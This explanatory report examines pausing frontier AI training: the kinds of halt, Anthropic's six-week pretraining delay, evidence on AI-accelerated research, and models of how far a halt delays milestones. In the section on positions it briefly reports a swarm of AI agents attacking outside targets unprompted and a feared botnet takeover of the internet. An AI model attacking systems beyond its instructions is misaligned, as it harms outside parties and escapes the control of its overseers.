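# Pausing frontier AI training: how much time it buys for oversight and defences

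## What a training pause is and what it is meant to buy

A training pause is a halt, by one or more AI companies, in the work that makes the most capable AI models stronger. A handful of companies build these frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. People who favour a pause want to give outside auditors time to inspect the companies, legislators and diplomats time to agree on rules, and the owners of vulnerable systems time to repair them. An open letter called for a pause in March 2023, and people inside the industry revived the idea in 2026. In July, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies asked for the means to slow down, and in November Anthropic announced that it had delayed one training run by at least six weeks.

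How much time a pause gives depends on what exactly stops, so it helps to know how companies make these models.

### How a frontier model comes about

Work on a new model begins with experiments. Researchers think of a change to the model's design, data or training method, write the code, and run a test to see whether the change helps. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that compute (computing capacity, counted in chips and hours) and researchers are each of little use without the other. Researchers need compute to tell their good ideas from their bad ones, and the chips have nothing useful to run until researchers design the experiments. Over time the experiments yield algorithmic progress, which means better methods that give the same capability for less compute.

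The best methods go into pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent. Part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. The next stage is internal use, and Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, observe that companies appear to use their best models this way for weeks to months before the public gets them. After the final step, release, part of the company's compute goes to inference, which is running the finished model for customers.

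These stages overlap. While one team post-trains the current model, others run experiments for the next one with the current model's help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. The work also needs research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running, but the evidence that models have it is thinner. Fist and Khan cite an Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, in which models proposed and tested their own hypotheses. The models achieved a 97% performance improvement, against 23% for two human researchers who had a similar five to seven days. This is a small sample, with only two people and one problem.

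Researchers disagree about how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half. A company whose researchers get more done has good reason to give them more compute, and the extra compute explains part of the acceleration.

### Five kinds of halt

The stages overlap, so a company can stop one and continue the others, and people use "pausing" or "slowing" to mean at least five different things.

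The narrowest kind of pause is to delay a single pretraining run. Anthropic's six-week delay is an example. One model starts its first stage of training later, while experiments, post-training and internal use continue.

A company can also finish a model and hold back its release. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. A delay keeps the model away from outsiders who might misuse it, but the company's own researchers can still use it, so work on its successor need not slow down.

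Under a waiting period, also called a deployment lag, a company may not use a new model to build stronger ones for a fixed time after training, though it may sell the model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day period. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, floated nine months in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). With a wait that long, the public would probably get each model before the company's research teams did, which the group counts as an advantage. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a stricter rule, called a freeze, under which companies may not use any model above a fixed capability level for AI research, however old the model is.

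A compute cap limits the share of a developer's compute that may go to capability research, but doesn't stop any stage of development outright. Capability research here means all work towards stronger models, including experiments, data, algorithms and training runs. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. The share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for other research, including safety research, rises from 4% to 11%.

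The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, expanding safety research delays new capabilities only if the extra chips come from capability research. If they come from the customers' share, capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. A company that announces more spending on safety has therefore not necessarily delayed new capabilities.

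The broadest halt stops all capability research. In the AI Futures Project's simplest version, the government requires companies to use their compute only for serving customers and leave the rest idle. Even then, engineers would keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models, and companies might stockpile training data for when the halt ends.

### Halt, delay and usable time

It is tempting to assume that a six-month pause buys six months. It may not, and to see why one has to keep three lengths of time apart. The length of the halt is how long the named activity stops. The delay is how much later some capability arrives as a result:

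*delay = arrival date with the halt − arrival date without the halt*

Usable time is the part of that delay in which auditors, defenders or legislators can finish something that lowers risk.

Suppose a company puts off a pretraining run by twelve weeks. Its researchers spend the twelve weeks improving the training method, and the model, once trained, reaches some dangerous level of skill four weeks later than it otherwise would have. The halt was twelve weeks and the delay four. If outside auditors need three of those weeks to get their contracts and computer accounts, they have one week for testing. A legislature that needs nine months to pass a bill has gained nothing it can use, unless the bill was nearly finished anyway. (The numbers are invented.)

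Many people in this debate now speak of "pacing" rather than pausing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines pacing as intervening so that AIs of a given capability level arrive later. This delay is the sensible quantity to aim at, but it is hard to measure because once a company has halted, nobody can observe when it would have reached that level had it continued. Every figure for the delay therefore rests partly on a model or a guess. Anyone estimating the delay also has to say whose arrival date they mean. If the leading company stops and a rival reaches that level first, the rival's date is the one that matters for the rest of the world.

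And a delay is always the delay of something in particular. Forecasters need named milestones, and three of them come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025):

- An **Automated Coder** can do all the coding work of a company that is trying to build human-level AI, and so replace its entire coding staff. The group has since added a rough test: the company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than do without AI.
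- A **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)** also has the research taste of the best human researcher. It fully automates AI research, and human researchers become obsolete.
- A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** matches or beats the leading human experts in almost every task that takes thought. Such a system could automate nearly all white-collar work, as Lifland (2026) puts it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

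Between an Automated Coder and a SAR, progress depends on how fast models acquire research taste and how much a shortage of compute for experiments limits the automated coding labour. After a SAR, AI improves itself. In the group's simulations, this last stage sometimes produces systems far beyond any human within months, and sometimes stalls until more compute arrives. In August 2026, its members' median dates for an Automated Coder ranged from 2027 to 2030. They say that data support only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses, and they call the step from research skill to general skill very rough.

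A single pause can delay these milestones by different amounts. In Lifland's projections, a waiting period delays TED-AI more than it delays SAR. That makes sense, since a rule against using new models for research slows progress most when models do most of the research.

### What the time is for

The other uses of a pause depend on audits, because without them nobody outside a company knows what it has built or whether it has stopped training. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asks every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether its models are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend.

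Politics moves slowly, and Amodei speaks of a pause as giving time for public deliberation. Larsen and Dean, more specifically, want governments to use the delay from their compute cap to set up a more durable regime, because they think the delay alone would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

A pause is also meant to buy time to build defences, though the prospects differ by field. Fist and Khan point out that in cybersecurity a new model can help defenders find and patch software flaws before attackers get the same model. They see no similar advantage in biology, where protective equipment and other safeguards might not arrive in time to stop an attack. AI companies also have their own defences to build. Anthropic delayed its training run partly to better secure its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use.

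Amodei's first priority is alignment research inside the companies, which explains why he changed his mind about timing. He argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes that an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

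### The main positions

AI staff published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July with 1,134 signatures, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). It has since reached 1,386. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", so that the option exists if the world needs it. They do not ask anyone to slow down now. They fear that automated AI research could advance capabilities faster than people can understand or control the results. They say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the means to slow down together do not yet exist. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence,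 signed but warned that pacing works only internationally and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

By September Amodei wanted AI development to actually slow down, for two reasons. Progress had sped up drastically since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Yet he has consistently refused to call for a full stop. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He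 writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The argument depends heavily on that last belief, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

The AI Futures Project wants a full stop. Writing for the group in December, Lifland proposed pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it takes to learn to build powerful AI systems safely. Amodei expects that an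 extra year or two would make a great difference. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very small takes many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, no purely domestic slowdown can be enough. The group was less united in August, when some members thought that slowing aggressively at once would be clearly good and others thought it would be neutral or weakly good.

Other people doubt that slowing is warranted at all. The chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train on, argued against it in September, advising "run as fast as you can" (Guardian report, quoted by Slashdot in *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). Fist and Khan take the case for pacing more seriously but list reasons why the feared acceleration may not come. Experiments may run short of compute, research effort may bring diminishing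 returns, and skill in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work. Fist and Khan would prepare now and slow down only if research crossed a risk threshold set in advance.

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised the Trump White House on AI, made a different objection, that companies that want to slow down do not need the government's permission (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). That is true for a company acting alone. Anthropic delayed its run and OpenAI held back Astra without asking anyone. But Amodei notes that some of the most useful agreements between competitors are legally difficult without government support.

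## What continues while a training run is stopped

### Anthropic's six-week delay

The only training halt now under way is a narrow one at Anthropic, which has delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and it wanted the extra weeks mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

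Anthropic itself will judge whether to restart. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*, the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

The halt covers the pretraining of this one model, not the rest of Anthropic's research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Smaller experiments and post-training continue, and researchers can prepare data for the January run. Customers keep the current models. But Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects, including alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). That takes skilled labour away from making models stronger, which a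 later start date alone would not do.

Two other measures are separate from the delay. Lotz mentions that Anthropic has paused model launches, which affects customers but not researchers. The 14-day waiting period for each new model that "advances the frontier" affects Anthropic's researchers instead, though they can still use the model's predecessor in the meantime.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was a pause at all, suggesting that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter thought an employee would expose such a public deception. A few days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published charts in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November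 model is clearly stronger overall than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A company with an unreleased model that strong has plenty to do before it needs the next one. This doesn't prove that the delay would have happened anyway, since Anthropic may well have had the chips and staff to work on that model and train the next one at the same time. Only the original schedule would settle the question.

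### What one run leaves untouched

Outsiders do not know how Anthropic divides its compute. METR had planned to check the split between capability and safety work this autumn, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. The best available figures are therefore for a hypothetical company in an example from Larsen and Dean. Capability research takes 64% of the company's compute before any cap, misuse monitoring takes 4%, and 7% sits idle.

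The 64% includes experiments, data work, training runs and, as Larsen and Dean count it, all the internal use of models that supports them. A single pretraining run is only part of one of these items. While the run is paused, the company can also use the chips set aside for it on the other items.

Larsen and Dean argue that slowing AI development requires either reducing one of its inputs (training compute, experiment compute, and human and automated labour) or making a company use them less efficiently. Anthropic has withheld training compute from one model for some weeks and cut human labour somewhat. The 14-day rule slightly reduces automated labour. Nothing in the announcement reduces experiment compute.

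### Stronger models from the same pretraining

OpenAI's recent history is evidence that not every other activity depends on pretraining, so stopping pretraining alone may not be enough.

The evidence uses a measure called pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average surprise at what actually comes next:

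*loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log p(token) over N tokens*

A lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity, another measure of prediction, is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2.5 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Except for GPT-4.5, which was larger, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

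This was close to an unplanned test of a pretraining pause. OpenAI kept training new models, but pretraining, the first stage, hardly improved for most of three years. Even so, the industry's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch links the change to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, it found a speed-up in three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

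Kaplan's article contains the same comparison model by model, using AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. The figures below come from the summary in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), published on a Japanese news site.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

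The model with the lowest loss, GPT-4.5, scores well below o3. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rises by 22 points while the loss barely changes. Epoch estimates that frontier models usually gain 16.6 points a year, so if the two indices have roughly the same scale, the 22-point rise is more than a year's progress with almost no improvement in pretraining. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

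A few hand-picked models can mislead, so Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate the effect more generally. Ivanov took 19 open-weight reasoning models (models that anyone can download and run) released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured their underlying pretrained models' perplexity on text published after their training. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A linear fit then separated the part of each model's ECI score associated with lower perplexity from the part associated with a later release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is about 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

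If that carries over to the leading companies, freezing the quality of pretraining would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it carries over. Companies would also put more effort into whatever the freeze still allowed, which would probably make the slowdown smaller.

### Better methods need smaller runs

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, and public estimates have typically been too high. According to 凤凰网, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many used far fewer. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

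Researchers often treat the strength of a model as depending on effective compute:

*effective compute = efficiency of the methods × training compute*

A limit on the size of a training run restricts only the compute used, while training methods can keep improving. Suppose methods become three times as efficient in a year (an invented rate). A company training exactly at the limit would end the year with a model that previously required three times the permitted compute.

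Efficiency gains can be much larger than that. The start-up Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the operations. The run took about half the compute that OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3 in 2020 and cost around half a million dollars. The comparison with DeepSeek covers both models before any post-training.

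Stopping large runs may matter more than this suggests, because many improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that they help little in small runs and a great deal in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that saves about 10% of the compute at 10^20 operations and three quarters at 10^25. Without large runs, a company cannot get these gains, and it may not find out which of its ideas would have produced them. Davidson expects scale dependence to slow AI-driven research only slightly, but that judgement is about companies in normal operation, and a ban on large runs would presumably make the slowdown bigger.

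Pretraining has also started to improve quickly again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, which give the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines to the losses and estimated the breakpoint from the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by 2% a year and then by 14%. Standard scaling laws, the rules of thumb that relate loss to compute, would have suggested a slowdown.

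The analysis rests on one company's models and a small sample of text. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, suspects that the bend comes from how the measurement was done, but Mowshowitz doubts this. It is also unclear why the capability indices do not bend in the same place. METR researchers have since suggested that models differ in how much they gain from longer answers, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is only a hypothesis.

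Even if the bend is real, AI-driven research need not be the cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) thinks that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used the computing capacity that had built up. The commenter treats this as the default explanation, without being certain of it. If this is right, OpenAI could still use the research from those two years in its next big run, and Anthropic can do the same with its research from between November and January.

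How much a company gives up by stopping pretraining depends on when it stops. OpenAI would have given up very little in 2024. In late 2026, loss is falling so fast that a company gives up more by missing a run, and Anthropic's delay is a greater sacrifice than it would have been when loss was flat.

### How much research fits into six weeks

The research that continues during the halt is also faster than it used to be. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

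Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This may be the assessment's most important finding for a pause on training runs, because it means that Anthropic's progress accelerated without its runs growing any faster.

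Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are also nearing the maximum, and METR is unsure how far results on well-specified tasks carry over to messier work. METR describes the estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as a guess.

The blogger nostalgebraist has a different explanation, in a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have been the reason. The likely cause then was large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic may just have adopted it a year later. The difference matters a great deal for predictions, since a one-off gain does not compound, but it matters less for the halt because a company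 can keep using either AI assistance or reinforcement learning while a pretraining run waits.

If METR is right about the cause, researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from better methods and from more training compute:

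*growth in capability = growth from methods + growth from training compute*

Suppose compute and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and compute still contributes one, methods must contribute three, or three times as much as before. Cotra's range for this factor is two to three. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase by the square of the factor, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at the higher pace, and after allowing for that, Cotra estimates that labour must increase about ten times.

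This is very uncertain, as Cotra says, though Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. Kwa (2026), also at METR, used different data, in which Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions behind this.

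With Cotra's factor of ten, six weeks with AI contain as much research labour as sixty weeks without it. The gain in capability is much smaller because experiments do not run ten times faster. At METR's doubled pace, six weeks of normal operation produce about as much progress as twelve weeks did before October 2025. Six weeks without the pretraining run must produce somewhat less, and estimating how much less requires models of the delay.

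### Pauses defined by the size of a run

The simplest rule for a pause would forbid training runs above some number of operations. A limit of 10^26 would have allowed most of the Claude models of 2026. Regulators could choose a lower limit, but they would have to keep lowering it as methods improved, and before long it would apply to companies with budgets like Magic's. The rule also would not restrict further post-training of existing models unless it counted those operations too.

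Pachocki proposes limiting the result of pretraining rather than the number of operations. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. The advantage is that a company that reaches the limit with clever methods and little compute would still have to stop.

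Kaplan welcomes the data but sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. A company can change the measured loss by changing how it arranges training or formats the test. And a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. As an extreme example of the second drawback, Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another of Anthropic's worries, that companies could spend the time below the limit finding better ways to train. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

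The first and third drawbacks apply equally to a limit on pretraining operations. A pause meant to hold back capabilities for long must also cover experiments and post-training. The compute cap from the previous section does this, and Kaplan gives a reason to think it would work when he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. With less compute for experiments, researchers find better methods more slowly, which makes the next run weaker. But a cap on research compute is harder to apply than a limit on the number of operations in one run, because someone has to sort every job on a company's chips into capability research or something else. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of the difference.

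## Why the delay is shorter than the halt

A company that stops all its research for six months ends up less than six months behind. Its chip orders keep arriving during the halt, so it restarts with more compute and does the postponed work faster than it would have without the halt. How much shorter the delay is than the halt depends on how fast compute grows, how much the extra compute speeds up research, and which milestone the delay is measured to.

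### Gan's progress equation

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes progress with one equation:

*dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε*

The left side is the speed at which capability rises. F is a capability index that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. K is the company's compute and x is the share that goes to capability research, so xK is research compute. φ(F) is research productivity, which rises with F because better models help more with research. Gan assumes it is ten times as high at TED-AI as at the Automated Coder. The exponent ε sets how strongly speed responds to research compute. Gan uses one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles the speed.

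*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that compute doubles every 6 months. Research capacity, the term (xK)^ε, then doubles every 12 months because the exponent ε is one half. At full speed, the climb from Automated Coder to TED-AI takes 18 months, with the first half of the index taking about 15 months and the second half about 3.

These values are illustrative, as Gan says. The 18 months come from the AI Futures Project, which offered the figure only as an example. The doubling time comes from historical data on the compute used in training runs, which may grow at a different rate from a company's whole stock of chips.

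### A six-month halt, step by step

A useful unit of research is the "starting-month", the work a company gets through in a month with the research capacity it has at the start. In Gan's equation, φ depends only on the capability already reached, so getting from one level to the next takes the same number of starting-months no matter when the company does the work.

Suppose the company halts completely for the first six months.

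1. After t months, research capacity is 2^(t/12) times its starting value. Adding this up over 18 months gives (12/ln 2) × (2^1.5 − 1), or about 31.7 starting-months for the whole climb.
2. In the first six months the company would have done (12/ln 2) × (2^0.5 − 1), or about 7.2 starting-months. The halt removes these.
3. At month 18, when it would have finished, the company still has 7.2 starting-months of work left. But its capacity is now 2.8 times the starting value and still rising, so the work takes only about 2.4 months.

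The six-month halt has delayed TED-AI by 2.4 months.

If the company halts at month 12 instead, it postpones the last six months of the climb, which contain 14.3 starting-months of work. It does that work between months 18 and 22.4, with more compute than it would have had between months 12 and 18, so the delay is 4.4 months. A later halt causes a longer delay because less time remains afterwards to catch up.

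With research capacity doubling every 12 months, Gan's result for any complete halt comes down to

*delay = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(h/12) − 1) × 2^(−r/12)]*

where h is the length of the halt in months and r is the number of months that were left until the milestone when the halt began.

| Complete halt | Delay of TED-AI if the halt begins at the start | Delay of TED-AI if it begins at month 12 |
|---|---|---|
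| 6 weeks | 15 days | 30 days |
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 4.4 months |
| 12 months | 5.2 months | 9.3 months |

Gan reports the 5.2 months. The other figures, here and in the variations below, are own calculations from Gan's equation.

The six-week row matches the length of Anthropic's delay, but Anthropic stopped one pretraining run and continued most of its other research. By this estimate, its halt sets progress back less than a complete halt would.

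### Which milestone is late

The table gives the delay of the last milestone. Gan points out that the next milestone after the halt is late by the full length of the halt, because the company has had no time to catch up. With a six-month halt at the start, a capability due the next day arrives six months late, one due in month 6 arrives 4.4 months late, and TED-AI arrives 2.4 months late. The time gained therefore depends on the milestone, from nearly the whole halt for someone who wants to patch software before the next model arrives to less than half of it for someone preparing for TED-AI.

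φ, which measures how much AI speeds up AI research, drops out of the formula because faster AI-driven research shortens the climb both before and after the halt. It still matters indirectly because it affects the time left until the milestone. If the full-speed climb took 36 months, a six-month halt at the start would delay TED-AI by less than one month, since compute would have three years to grow.

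The delay also depends heavily on how fast compute grows, and would equal the halt if compute did not grow at all. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute grows about 2.2-fold a year, whereas Gan assumes fourfold growth. With 2.2 in the equation and the same 18-month climb, the six-month halt causes a delay of 3.5 months. That is probably a slight overestimate, because Epoch counts the stock in dollars and a dollar buys more computing each year.

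A company can also choose to preserve the full delay. After a six-month halt its compute has doubled, so it can follow its old schedule six months late by giving research 25% of its compute instead of the 50% that Gan assumes at full speed. After a year-long halt, 12.5% is enough. Gan calls this a replay. A halt followed by a limit on research compute can therefore delay every milestone by the full length of the halt, while the spare chips serve customers or safety research. But somebody has to enforce that limit after the halt ends, when the company has a strong incentive to use its new chips for research.

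### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is computing capacity that builds up during a halt and allows faster progress afterwards. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang more broadly, as how much more capable leading companies could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more training compute. One can measure a compute overhang as a multiple of the compute in use when the halt began.

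At Gan's growth rate, a six-month halt produces an overhang of 2 and a one-year halt an overhang of 4. Because of the exponent, research speed jumps by less, to 1.4 times its old level after six months and 2 times after a year. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a worldwide five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities, followed by no restrictions at all. Five years contain ten doublings at Gan's rate, so the overhang would be about 1,000 and research would restart at 32 times its old speed. If growth were 2.2-fold a year instead, the overhang would be about 50 and research would restart at about seven times its old speed.

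I doubt that companies would buy chips at either rate through five years without a new model to sell.

AI companies buy chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect better models. A long ban would reduce both, which would slow the growth of compute and leave a smaller overhang. In Gan's model, compute grows at the same rate whatever the company does, so the model omits this effect.

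AI Impacts describes two extreme views of what happens after a halt. In one, there is an underlying curve of progress, and a company that resumes jumps back up to it, so the delay soon disappears. In the other, progress continues at the old rate from where it stopped, and the delay permanently equals the length of the halt. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere in between but doesn't know where. Gan's equation gives an intermediate answer, in which a six-month halt leaves a delay of 2.4 months at the end of the climb.

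There are good reasons to doubt that companies would fully catch up after a halt. Companies learn from each large run how to do the next, so a run of 10^28 operations goes better if the company did one of 10^27 the year before. A halt interrupts this learning, along with the revenue, talent, data and research help that better models bring. AI Impacts also asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model trained with the same compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been much weaker, chips alone cannot make up for missing research. The search for overhangs in other technologies found no examples, although AI Impacts doubts that any really close analogue exists.

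Critics used the overhang argument against the six-month pause proposed in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* distinguishes hardware, which would have kept improving, from algorithms, whose progress the pause might have slowed only slightly. It also reports the objection that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, in which case the pause would have caused no delay.

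An overhang can also make a halt dangerous, because a company that restarts with more compute passes through the most capable levels faster. *The scramble*, a 2026 planning document for pacing AI development, leaves open whether companies in a slowdown should also stop accumulating chips.

### When the chips themselves come more slowly

A slowdown in the supply of compute works differently from a training pause, because no unused chips pile up. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how such a slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

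Their derivation has three steps. First, the time horizon depends on effective compute:

*growth of time horizon = s × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)*

Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The paper's estimate is about 0.45, so multiplying effective compute by ten nearly triples the time horizon.

Second, better algorithms come from experiments, and ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to that growth:

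*growth of algorithms = k × growth of experimental compute*

Third, suppose training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate as the total. Then

*growth of time horizon = s × (1 + k) × growth of total compute*

Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, s must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A time horizon that doubled every 7 months would then double every 14.

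Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant by comparing models that differ in compute but share the same algorithms. They used several sizes of model from two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They allowed each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, and a single slope for both families then explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in time horizon on logarithmic scales. The line flattened somewhat at the top, perhaps partly because Meta trained its small and large models on the same amount of data, so they differ in how efficiently they used their training compute. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 94.9%.

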